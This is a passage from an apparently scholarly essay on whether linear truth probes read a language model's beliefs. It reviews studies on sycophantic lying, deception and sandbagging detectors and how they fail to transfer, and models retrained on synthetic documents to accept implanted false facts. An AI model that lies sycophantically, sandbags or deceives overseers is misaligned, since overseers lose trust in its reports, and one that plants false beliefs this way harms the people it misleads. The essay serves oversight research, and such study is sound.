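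This geometry is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, but the main model has 3,584 activations at each layer, and two random directions in that space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in magnitude. Two probes could therefore have a cosine well below 0.5 and still have something in common. Sparse probes can also exaggerate differences, because when several activations carry the same information, training may keep one for one task and a different one for another.

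The transfer results don't depend on these measures. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six collections and tested it on the seventh, it did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh. A more complex system of 16 small neural networks did no better. Yet a single linear probe trained on all seven collections did only slightly worse than probes trained on each collection separately, which is evidence against their conclusion that the different geometries of truth are "irreconcilable".

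Their probes also had a different task from Marks and Tegmark's. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake without detecting it has no belief that its answer is wrong, so the probe must rely on other signs of error, which may well differ between arithmetic and biology.

An overseer with an unfamiliar task could try to compensate by accepting fewer answers. On tasks left out of training, the probes with their ordinary cutoff accepted an average of 34% of wrong answers and 52% of right ones. With the most cautious method Azizian and colleagues tried, the probes accepted only 9% of wrong answers, but also only 24% of right ones.

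### True, false and neither

A probe may also fail because it has only two categories. If a model has never learned anything about Bissau, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is neither true nor false according to the model's information, but a two-way probe still labels it one or the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Ordinary truth probes often confidently classified these sentences as true or false, even when they could abstain.

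They therefore trained three probes for each model, one each to separate true, false and invented statements from the rest. A combination of the three worked better than the two-way probes, including on subjects it hadn't been trained on. The directions for "true" and "false" scored 1.93 on a measure that is 1 for two directions on the same line and 2 for directions at right angles. If truth and falsehood were simply opposites, the directions should have pointed in opposite ways and scored 1.

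Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically, but the way they trained the probes could produce this result even if models did. If the average activations for true, false and invented statements formed an equilateral triangle, true and false would be at opposite ends of one line. But the "true" probe has to separate true statements from both other kinds, so its direction would run from the midpoint between "false" and "invented" to "true". The "false" direction would run from the midpoint between "true" and "invented" to "false". These two directions would be 120 degrees apart, not 180. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a third signal than for an asymmetry between truth and falsehood.

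It is also unclear whether the third signal represents a lack of information or only the strangeness of the names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that researchers still need to check the invented statements against real gaps in what models know.

They then tested whether the directions affect a model's output. They shifted the activations partway through a sentence, for example after "The city of Riga is in", and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.439 for their own "true" direction and 0.155 for the direction from the averages method. The general direction of Bürger and colleagues had nearly as large an effect as the "true" direction, at 0.411, although it transferred less well as a classifier. So a direction can strongly influence the model and still make a poor probe for new subjects.

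### Truth, sycophancy and expectation

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, try to reconcile the evidence for one direction with the evidence for many. They propose that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from some that work for every kind of statement to some that work for only one. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and five types of truth:

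- *Definitional:* "A triangle has three sides."
- *Empirical:* "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- *Logical:* "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- *Fictional:* "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- *Ethical:* descriptions of actions, which the model calls wrong or not wrong.

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model a science or mathematics question on its own, then asked it again with an introduction from a user who claimed relevant expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and proposed an answer. If the model dropped its original answer for the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. For comparison, they kept the question and biography the same but had the user propose the model's original answer.

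In the expectation-inverted set, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues labelled the false statements honest and the true ones lies.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Performance varied much more on other kinds of examples, as these approximate scores show.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
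|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The five types of truth | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five types of truth | 0.28 |

The score of 0.28 is less alarming than it looks, because this probe was trained on labels that called falsehoods honest. A probe that learned literal truth from those labels would point the wrong way and score close to 0 on ordinary statements. The ordinary truth probes' score of 0.55 on the expectation-inverted set is more informative. It falls between the 0 that a perfect probe for literal truth would score and the 1 that a perfect probe for meeting the user's expectations would score.

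The probe may not have failed on sycophancy. An expert's opinion is evidence, and the model may have been persuaded by it. If the model believed its answer in both versions of the conversation, a perfect probe for belief would have no difference to detect and would score 0.5. The model gave in to the user on only 8.5% of questions, and less often the more confident it had been in its first answer, as someone open to persuasion would. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, where its final answer was definitely false. But if the model was persuaded, the fault is the model's for giving up a true answer, and the probe may have measured its belief correctly.

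A probe trained on the sycophancy set did separate the two versions, so their activations differ in some way. But the user contradicts the model's original answer in every "lie" and agrees with it in every honest case, so the probe could be detecting the user's disagreement rather than dishonesty. Including conversations where the user disagreed and the model kept its answer would help tell these explanations apart.

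### A measure that predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity was a poor guide to how well their probes would transfer. It gives equal weight to every dimension of the activations, including thousands along which the activations hardly vary. They replaced it with a measure that takes this variation into account. For probes with weights a and b,

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

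where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each dimension and how they vary together.

Suppose there were only two activations, which vary independently with standard deviations of 100 and 1. Probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) would rank almost any set of sentences in nearly the same order, because the first activation accounts for most of the variation in both sums. The new measure reflects this similarity with a value of +0.98, whereas the ordinary cosine is −0.98, which would suggest that the probes are near opposites.

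Across pairs of datasets, the new measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This result casts further doubt on arguments that infer separate representations of truth from low cosines, including part of Azizian and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't undermine the evidence from their poor transfer scores.

The measure is mathematically the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test sentences, before those outputs are squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. One of the probes was trained on the same kind of sentence and ranks the test sentences almost perfectly, so any probe that correlates closely with it must do well too. This makes the 98% figure less surprising. An overseer also couldn't use the measure to predict transfer to a domain without labels, because training the probe for that domain requires them.

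### What post-training changes

Ying and colleagues used the same measure to compare chat models with their base models, the versions not yet trained to be helpful assistants. Probes trained on the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The directions for sycophancy and for other kinds of truth were also less similar in the chat models. In the Qwen models, this difference appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly during training.

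The probes were made with the same recipe in both versions, so the recipe alone can't explain the drop. Post-training seems to have changed the model so that a factual truth probe is less useful for this purpose, but the model may still have the information. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but their comparison doesn't show whether either caused the other.

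### Whether poor transfer rules out a general direction

Ying and colleagues argue that when a probe trained on one domain fails on another, this shows only that training didn't find a general truth direction, not that the model lacks one. Their reasoning is sound. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) points out that many directions will fit a training set with fewer examples than dimensions. Most of the truth types had about 1,200 examples, and the activations have 8,192 dimensions, so a probe could fit the examples perfectly along a direction that fails on other domains.

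To show that general directions exist, Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together. It did about as well on each domain as the best specialised probe. They then repeatedly removed the direction they had found from the activations and trained a new probe. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, worked well across domains. After removing these and others that worked for several domains, they could still find directions that worked for one domain and were close to chance on the rest. In another test, they erased the information that predicted one type of truth and retrained the probes. The retrained probes transferred to some domains and failed on others, as we would expect if types of truth share some directions but not all.

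But a probe can succeed on every domain even if the model has nothing that represents truth in general. Suppose a model had k separate truth directions, e₁ to eₖ, all of length 1 and at right angles, one for each subject. A statement about subject i moves the activations by t·eᵢ, where t is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Now add the directions together:

w = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ

Since w·(t·eᵢ) = t for every subject, a probe with weights w correctly classifies statements on every subject. The only drawback is a weaker signal, because true and false statements are 1/√k times as far apart along w as along their own subject's direction (0.38 times for seven subjects).

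Azizian and colleagues' results look rather like this. Adding up the weights of their seven specialised probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data, and both did slightly worse than the specialised probes themselves. A direction of this kind is a useful average, although it may not match any single direction that the model uses.

A sum of separate directions can't explain all of Ying and colleagues' results. If the model's directions were entirely separate, a probe trained on definitions would score 0.5 on empirical facts, but theirs scored 0.99. The factual types of truth must therefore share something that a probe can find from one type alone. The exceptions are sycophancy and inverted expectations, which the training data must include for a probe to find the general direction.

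Including the expectation-inverted set creates a different problem. To do well, the joint probe has to rank false statements above true ones whenever the prompt calls for dishonesty, and true ones above false ones otherwise. It therefore detects something closer to the answer the situation calls for than to literal truth, like the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a deception probe with a similar fault. It flagged a truthful reply as deceptive, perhaps because the model's role, such as speaking for a company, called for a lie. In the cases that matter most, both probes would mislead an overseer who wants to know whether a statement is true.

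"General" also has a stricter sense, in which a direction should work for kinds of statement left out of the training. Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe on new examples from familiar domains. Azizian and colleagues left out a whole task, which is closer to an overseer's situation, and the probes did badly on it. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained probe.

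### Whether the model uses the general direction

A direction that exists only because a researcher combined several others is a poor candidate for the model's belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use is one way to check this, and Ying and colleagues' steering experiment on Llama-3.1-8B comes close to applying it. They paired the correct answer to each of 1,024 factual questions with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. Then they shifted the model's activations along each direction and measured the change in the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

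Steering along fourteen domain-specific directions raised the log odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average (multiplying the odds by about 1.05), while steering along the general direction lowered them by 0.07 (multiplying the odds by about 0.93). Both effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at +0.10 and −0.11. When it favoured the wrong answer, steering had very little effect.

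Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise found that being able to detect deception does not guarantee being able to control it.

However, steering along the general direction changed the answers about as much as steering along the specific directions did, although it made them worse, so the experiment doesn't show that the general direction has no effect. One likely reason the answers got worse is that the researchers included sycophancy when they looked for the general direction, and steering along the direction specific to sycophancy made the answers worse still. A direction shared by only the factual types of truth might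 have improved them. The questions also tested only factual recall. To find out whether the model uses the general direction when it changes its answer under pressure from a user, researchers would have to steer along it in those conversations and see whether the model returned to its original answer.

If a model does rely on the specific directions, then on Lyons's account, judging a claim about medicines and judging one about cities would count as different methods. False beliefs about medicines would then not make a belief about cities unsafe, even on the globalised version of safety. The model's beliefs would qualify as knowledge more easily, but an overseer would find it harder to confirm that they do, because each domain would need its own probe and reliable labels.

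## Models retrained to answer falsely or to accept false facts

Researchers can test what a probe's readings depend on by retraining the model, which comes close to changing one thing about it and leaving the rest alone. They can train the model to give false answers in certain circumstances and check whether the readings match the answers or the truth. They can also train it on text that asserts something false and check whether the readings change to match the text. An overseer would want the first kind of training to leave the readings unchanged, but it is less obvious what an overseer should want from the second.

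### Changing only the answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, each with two sets of answers. They trained models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice", and to follow an often-wrong rule if it contained "Bob". For example, under "Bob", the model had to say that a city was the capital of its region if it was the region's largest city. They trained eight models of up to 12 billion parameters separately on each question set, which made 96 retrained models.

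They then trained probes on the Alice prompts and tested them on the Bob prompts. On the Alice prompts the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, as on the ally trials in Jayabahu's game, so a probe could have learned to read either. Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by

share of the gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a final-layer probe trained and tested on Alice prompts with correct labels. The floor is the AUROC of a final-layer probe trained on Bob prompts to predict Bob's answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. A harder test used probes trained on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions and tested on the hardest quarter of the Bob questions. The best method recovered 75% of the gap in this test, with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

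These results come from the middle layers. In later layers, the readings sometimes followed the model's output, as they did in Jayabahu's reward-trained models. Mallen and colleagues avoided those later layers by choosing the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice prompts as the best layer's probe. An overseer could use this rule without having caught the model giving a false answer.

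This is fairly good evidence of adherence, which requires the reading for a true statement to stay high when the circumstances change slightly. Here the change is a name, which reverses many of the model's answers but has little effect on the readings.

But this is an easy case. Half of the retraining rewarded correct answers, so computing them remained useful, and the model could use the name to choose what to output. That would not hold for a model trained to mislead people on some subject in every context. The trigger was also a single word, and anomaly detectors trained without any Bob prompts could pick them out with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Finally, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell which layers and methods worked.

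Even with these advantages, the results were uneven. On school-science questions, the best method overall recovered only 40% of the gap in the harder test. On questions about capitals, the models had barely learned Bob's wrong answers, so there was little gap to recover. Varying the wording of the prompts in one model reduced the average share recovered from 63% to 41%. Contrast-consistent search, the method that uses no labels, dropped from 67% to about zero.

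### Playing a character

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters such as Darwin. They took readings for false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that light waves travel through an ether. They scaled the readings so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

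The study compared three kinds of training. The lightest used 300 answers in the voice of a historical character. A more thorough version also trained the model to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones and to describe itself as the character. The third used no historical character, but an existing recipe for "emergent misalignment", in which training on harmful material in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in many others. The readings for that model are for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible.

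| Training | Rise in the reading for false claims | Stands by the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The 300 answers were enough to make the model identify itself as the character 98% of the time, but the readings hardly changed. This fits Mallen and colleagues' result. The second row is harder to interpret because the model stood by its false claims about as often as the misaligned model did, but its readings rose less than half as much. The model may have been accepting the claims for the sake of the role, or the probe may have missed part of the change.

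The last row covers different claims from the other two, and its behavioural figures cover a wider range of statements, so some of the contrast may come from the subject matter. Because misalignment training turned the truth direction by about 55 degrees, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each retrained model. The old probe showed an equal or larger rise in the misaligned models, so the new probes didn't cause the rise.

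### Implanting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents to implant 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they prepared a detailed account of a world where it was true and had another language model generate 40,000 documents from that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these documents with as many ordinary web pages for training.

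The claims varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's original training data ended, so nothing in that data could contradict them. Others were believable falsehoods about earlier events, or technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

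Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on unrelated general knowledge and applied it to pairs of statements, one with the implanted claim and one with the truth. They counted a success only if the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the truth as false. The probe usually did both, except with the most blatant falsehoods. Plausibility also predicted the model's behavior. The probability the original model gave to the false option explained nearly 60% of the variation in success on most of their tests.

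A prompt asserting the claim had much the same effect on the probe's readings as retraining did. But the prompted model often gave up the claim when another model argued against it, while the retrained model usually defended it. When Slocum and colleagues added a warning that the model had been trained on something false, the readings for the claims also dropped further in the prompted model than in the retrained one. A single reading therefore can't distinguish a temporary assumption from a settled one, though readings under several prompts might.

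They also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, in which they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained probes to separate true from false on these and on 20 facts they had not implanted, testing each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes could learn from labelled examples of implanted falsehoods, and they caught most of those in the left-out topics, but missed all the claims about events after the original training data and three of the five about earlier events.

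A probe that flags an implanted claim may be detecting something other than disbelief. The generated documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and one such probe relied partly on features that respond to whether something is normal or hypothetical. The model's behaviour was also mixed for the least plausible claims. After training on the false law of gravity, it used the inverse cube in physics problems but could identify the law as an error when asked to criticise a text.

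*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out a circularity in using implanted facts to study belief. To know whether the training worked, researchers must already be able to tell what the model believes, which is the problem they set out to solve. Slocum and colleagues' best reply is that they also have evidence from the model's behavior. For plausible claims, the probe readings agree with how the model writes code, makes estimates and responds to argument.

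### One falsehood taught in two ways

The two designs differ less than they seem to, since both retrain the model on text. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) compared them directly by teaching a model false versions of 12 recent events. The instructions for one set of training answers were to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The instructions for the other set described a world where the false version had happened and what followed from it. The researchers removed the instructions before training the model on the answers.

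Both kinds of training made the model assert the falsehood. But after the model was trained on the coherent story, the false version usually had a higher reading than the true one. The true version did better after training on the bare assertions. Slocum and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend a claim was true. Without that instruction, the model no longer accepted the claim.

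The readings contained information that the answers didn't. Among the models trained on bare assertions, those whose readings still favored the truth most strongly also gave the most harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that the conflict between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true causes the misalignment. The correlation can't establish that, because it is based on 12 facts that differ in many other ways.

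### Forgeries and testimony

Suppose someone learns Roman history from books, and a prankster slips in several forged ones about concrete that absorbs methane. The reader comes to believe the story, but this belief isn't knowledge because it's false. It is harder to say whether the reader's true beliefs are knowledge, since they also came from books and a good forgery could have replaced them. But if the mere possibility of forgery ruled out knowledge, nobody would know much history.

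The same applies to a model. Slocum and colleagues' experiment resembles the imagined one with documents that name Dalgety as Australia's capital, and it too tests only the link from the text to the reading. A reading that stayed the same however the text changed couldn't be sensitive to a fact that reaches the model only through text. So it counts in the model's favour that the readings follow forged documents, provided that honest authors would have written something else if the facts had been different.

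The blatant falsehoods don't count against this. The model had already learned from a huge amount of text in which gravity follows an inverse square law, and 40,000 documents had to outweigh all of it. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the earlier text would have described that law too.

Whether the readings are safe depends on how easily forgeries could have got into the training text. Many people have a motive to lie about a war or a company's products, but few have one to lie about Roman concrete. A model's readings could therefore be safe for Roman concrete and unsafe for the other subjects, even if it learned about them all in the same way. The activations might not show this difference, because it depends on which texts were available for training. The implanted claims typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so a few forgeries probably wouldn't displace a well-covered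 fact, though they might do more damage on a subject that hardly anyone has written about.

Models treat their sources differently from how a reader would. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and this made no real difference to how far the model accepted the claims. They also began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice had little or no effect on acceptance, except for blatantly false claims. Yet models readily recognised such documents as untrustworthy when asked directly.

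A person who reads "this book is a hoax" on the cover and believes the book anyway is using a method closer to believing whatever they read often enough, so they are not an innocent victim of forgery. This makes the safety condition harder to meet, because even forgeries labeled as such can produce false beliefs, and more of the possible errors count as nearby. It needn't rule out knowledge where the sources are honest. A small child who believes everything can still learn from truthful parents. Someone who thinks knowledge requires good reasons could disagree, and would have a stronger case against the model than against the well-read person, who would at least have noticed the cover.

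### Whether probes reveal more than answers

Probes need labels and access to a model's internals, so they are worth using only if they provide information that the model's answers don't. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined whether they do in *Cognitive Dissonance*, at a time when some researchers were describing disagreements between a model's answers and its activations as lies. They compared linear probes with the probabilities that two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, assigned to possible answers. For GPT-J, the probe was 71.0% accurate on a set of factual assertions, compared with 50.4% for the answers. On science questions the figures were 88.6% and 84.1%, and on general yes-or-no questions they were almost equal.

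Liu and colleagues then looked at the confidence of the probe and of the model's answers. They used the label "deception", in quotation marks, only when the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong. Such cases were common only for the factual assertions, where the probe also made many mistakes. In most disagreements, either the probe or the answer had low confidence. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right.

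The comparison also favoured the probes because they had learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, the trained model beat the probe applied to the original model by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the assertions, but did worse than the probe by 1.7 points on the general questions.

Besides the probability that a model would produce each candidate answer, Gekhman and colleagues measured how likely it was to reply "True" when asked whether the candidate was correct. The second measure was the best output-based score in every test, though the probe still beat it. One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma, one of the three models, gave most of its probability to "BMW". When asked to check the candidates, it was equally likely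 to reply "True" for "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although Gemma had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 attempts raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7% on average. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%, but an overseer who doesn't know the correct answer can't add it.

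Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, sets of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. In half of the 1,200 cases it didn't. The model answered "YES" every time, so its answers didn't distinguish the valid cases from the invalid ones, but a linear probe on its internal activations did, with an AUROC of 0.964.

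Before a model outputs a word, it gives every possible word a score. Villuri and colleagues ranked the conclusions by the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO". This needs no probe, and its AUROC was 0.887. The difference was larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was above zero for all of them, so the model always answered "YES". Moving the cutoff, which is a single number, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the score difference shrank from 0.076 to 0.008.

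Some of the probe's success came from another feature. With the premises removed, a probe could still identify the valid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, presumably because many of the false ones sounded implausible. Villuri and colleagues therefore added a task where plausibility couldn't help, in which the model had to say where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On long paths, neither the probe nor the score difference did much better than chance. On short paths, the probe reached 0.704 and the score difference 0.587, so the activations held noticeably more information than the output.

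Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already present in a model's output scores but is missed because the cutoff is misplaced. This is convincing for their logic task, but it can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, which compares how candidates rank against one another. A misplaced cutoff doesn't affect those rankings. The results may differ because the first task involves checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt, while the second involves recalling facts such as who makes an obscure bus.

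None of these three studies used models trained to answer falsely, where an overseer would most want a probe. Mallen and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage can be large in such models, since the probes recovered most of what the Bob answers concealed. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found the opposite in a model they trained on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The worse the answers they used, the less well a truth probe could tell answers of that kind from correct ones. Yet when the retrained model had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, its output probabilities still favoured the right one.

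## What an aligned model's knowledge would require

People who talk about eliciting a model's knowledge usually want the model to know something and the overseer to come to know it by reading a probe. Either can happen without the other.

Suppose a model has a reliable inspection report in its prompt and knows from it that a bridge is unsafe. The overseer has ten probes that did equally well on the training examples, but only one is accurate on engineering questions. The other nine would classify the bridge as safe. The overseer happens to pick the accurate probe and comes to believe that the bridge is unsafe, but doesn't know it as the model does, because picking that probe was luck.

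Conversely, an overseer can learn something from a model's activations that the model itself doesn't know, as a botanist can learn a tree's age from its rings. Suppose a model processes a laboratory's measurements of a blood sample. Its activations at an early layer carry information about whether the sample is contaminated, but the model never uses it. The overseer has checked a probe at that layer against further laboratory tests on thousands of similar samples. When the probe flags the next sample, the overseer can know that it is contaminated, but the model doesn't know this because it has no belief about contamination.

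An overseer who learns about the world through a model's beliefs depends on both the beliefs and the probe. Suppose the model's yes-or-no beliefs are right 95% of the time, the probe reads them correctly 95% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. The chance that a reading is right about the world is then

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The second product covers cases where the model is wrong and the probe misreads it, so the errors cancel. In 25 of every 10,000 readings, the overseer gets a true belief by the same kind of luck as the person who looks at the stopped clock.

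What has to go right depends on the overseer's purpose.

| The overseer wants to | What the reading or report has to track | Must the model's belief be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect lies | What the model believes | No |
| Learn facts that people can't check | The facts themselves | Yes, if the overseer learns them through the belief |
| Trust what the model reports about itself | The internal state it reports | No |

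### Detecting lies

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) sets out the standard philosophical view of lying and deception. On this view, you lie when you assert something false that you don't believe. You deceive someone when you intentionally cause them to have a false belief, which you can do without asserting anything, as an athlete does with a feint. A sincere mistake is neither. If a model recommends an outdated drug dose because it believes the dose is right, a perfect probe for literal truth would flag the recommendation, but a perfect lie detector would not.

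A lie detector therefore has to be sensitive to the model's belief, meaning that it would not have flagged a statement if the model had believed it. The belief doesn't have to meet any of the conditions for knowledge. The person who looked at the stopped clock believes that it is noon but doesn't know it, and would still be lying if they told someone it was three.

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies, so they first have to find out what the model believes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models questions neutrally, then asked again under pressure, such as a threat or a role to play, and looked for conflicting answers. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families. When they had GPT-5 check the labels against the full record, about a quarter changed. Many of the doubtful cases involved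 sycophancy, where a user's opinion sometimes made the answer vary at random instead of moving it towards that opinion.

Hopkins and colleagues trained models to answer the question "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts, rather than probing activations. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in the training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking without any training. One explanation they consider is that the pressure put on the model changed what it believed. A model playing a company's spokesperson might believe the company's account of a product recall for as long as it plays the role. Some of the "lies" would then be sincere errors, and a detector trained on them would learn to notice a change of context.

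Linear probes for deception have a similar weakness. According to *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), early probe studies mostly tested factual falsehood rather than strategic deception. In *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, which covers models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.468 across 30 tests on other datasets. Probes trained on role-playing scored 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. This means they rated the honest response as more deceptive in 73% to 84% of pairs of honest and deceptive responses. Larger models may do better, but Kumar also reports that probes scoring above 0.96 on clean tests collapse when the data change.

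Even a perfect lie detector would miss a model that conceals something without asserting a falsehood. Not all concealment is wrong, however. Williams and colleagues give the example of a mechanism that withholds public figures' home addresses, and developers should probably keep such a mechanism. An overseer who finds that a model is withholding something therefore still has to judge whether it should.

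### Facts that people cannot check

An overseer who wants to know whether a design has a flaw that no engineer can find needs more than an honest model. The model has to be right, and the readings have to be safe on questions for which nobody has labels. The following argument concludes that testing can't establish this:

1. People can measure a probe's errors only on statements they can check.
2. However well the probe does on those statements, a rival feature could explain its success equally well. One such feature is what people would conclude.
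3. What people would conclude differs from the truth on some statements that they can't check.
4. If the probe reads what people would conclude, it could easily mislead the overseer about those statements, so its readings there aren't safe.
5. Success on checkable statements therefore doesn't establish that readings on uncheckable ones are safe.

The conclusion is about evidence, so the readings may still be safe. If they are, many defenders of safety would allow that the overseer can know things from them without being able to show it. But knowledge the overseer can't demonstrate is little help to someone who has to decide whether to approve the design.

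The argument does not give a reason to distrust every scientific instrument. Galileo could check his telescope against distant buildings but not against the moons of Jupiter. Its lenses worked the same way whether or not anyone could check what they showed. The human simulator, by contrast, agrees with the labels wherever they exist because the labels are people's own judgments.

More tests of the same kind don't help. By Bayes's rule,

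odds after testing = odds before testing × (chance of the results if the probe reads truth / chance of the results if it reads the rival)

If truth and the rival give the same answer for every test statement, the fraction is 1, and even a million correct readings leave the odds unchanged. Suppose instead that they disagree on one statement, and that a probe that reads truth would get it right 95% of the time, while a probe that reads the rival would get it right only 5% of the time. A single correct reading then multiplies the odds by 19. A good reply to the argument has to supply evidence from statements where truth and the rival disagree.

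Mallen and colleagues' probes, trained on easy questions, recovered most of the gap on hard ones, which is some evidence against the idea that they read what an ordinary labeler would say. But people can be fooled on easy questions too. Someone watching a hacked camera would confidently give the wrong answer to "Is the diamond still there?" A closer test would be to show labelers only the camera's footage, withhold a second sensor's record from them, and check whether the probe catches thefts they missed. Success would be good evidence that the probe can catch thefts that fool the camera, but weaker evidence that it can catch thefts that fool both devices.

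Researchers can also separate the labels deliberately, as von Klinski and colleagues did for compliance and likelihood. This is harder when the rival is human opinion, because someone has to know the truth in cases where the labelers are wrong. The Alignment Research Center held a contest for training methods that would rule out the human simulator without correct labels for those cases. Two of the approaches it discusses resemble conditions on knowledge.

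One approach, which resembles sensitivity, rewards a reporter when its answers change with the predictor's internal state. This should count against the human simulator, whose answers depend only on the footage. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among situations that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary with the state without depending on where the diamond is.

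Another approach, which is closer to safety, penalizes a reporter whose answers jump between nearby cases. For example, in a series of thefts, the robber puts up a screen in front of the camera showing a film of the untouched room. The screen goes up in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it is too fast for the camera to catch. Hardly anything about the theft changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator's answer switches from "The diamond is gone" to "The diamond is there". However, the training process has to measure nearness in the predictor's activations, which can be misleading. If the predictor stores its information as sentences, inserting "not" changes its state only slightly but greatly changes the situation it describes.

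Both approaches fail because they concern how answers vary with the model's internal state, whereas sensitivity and safety concern how beliefs relate to the world.

A more promising reply is to examine how the model uses a direction, which can provide evidence that doesn't come from labels. Glover's *Caught and Corrected* describes a single direction that detects deception a model chose for itself and also pushes the model towards telling the truth, even against explicit orders in its prompt. This alone doesn't exclude the rival explanation, since a model that learned to please people would also use a representation of what they will accept. Testing which outputs depend on the direction would be more informative. In the vault example, researchers could shift the predictor's activations from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone" and check whether it now forecasts a lower weight on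 a scale under the pedestal. If the direction represents what viewers would think, that forecast shouldn't change. Researchers can run this test without knowing where the diamond is, but the predictor has to forecast more than the camera shows.

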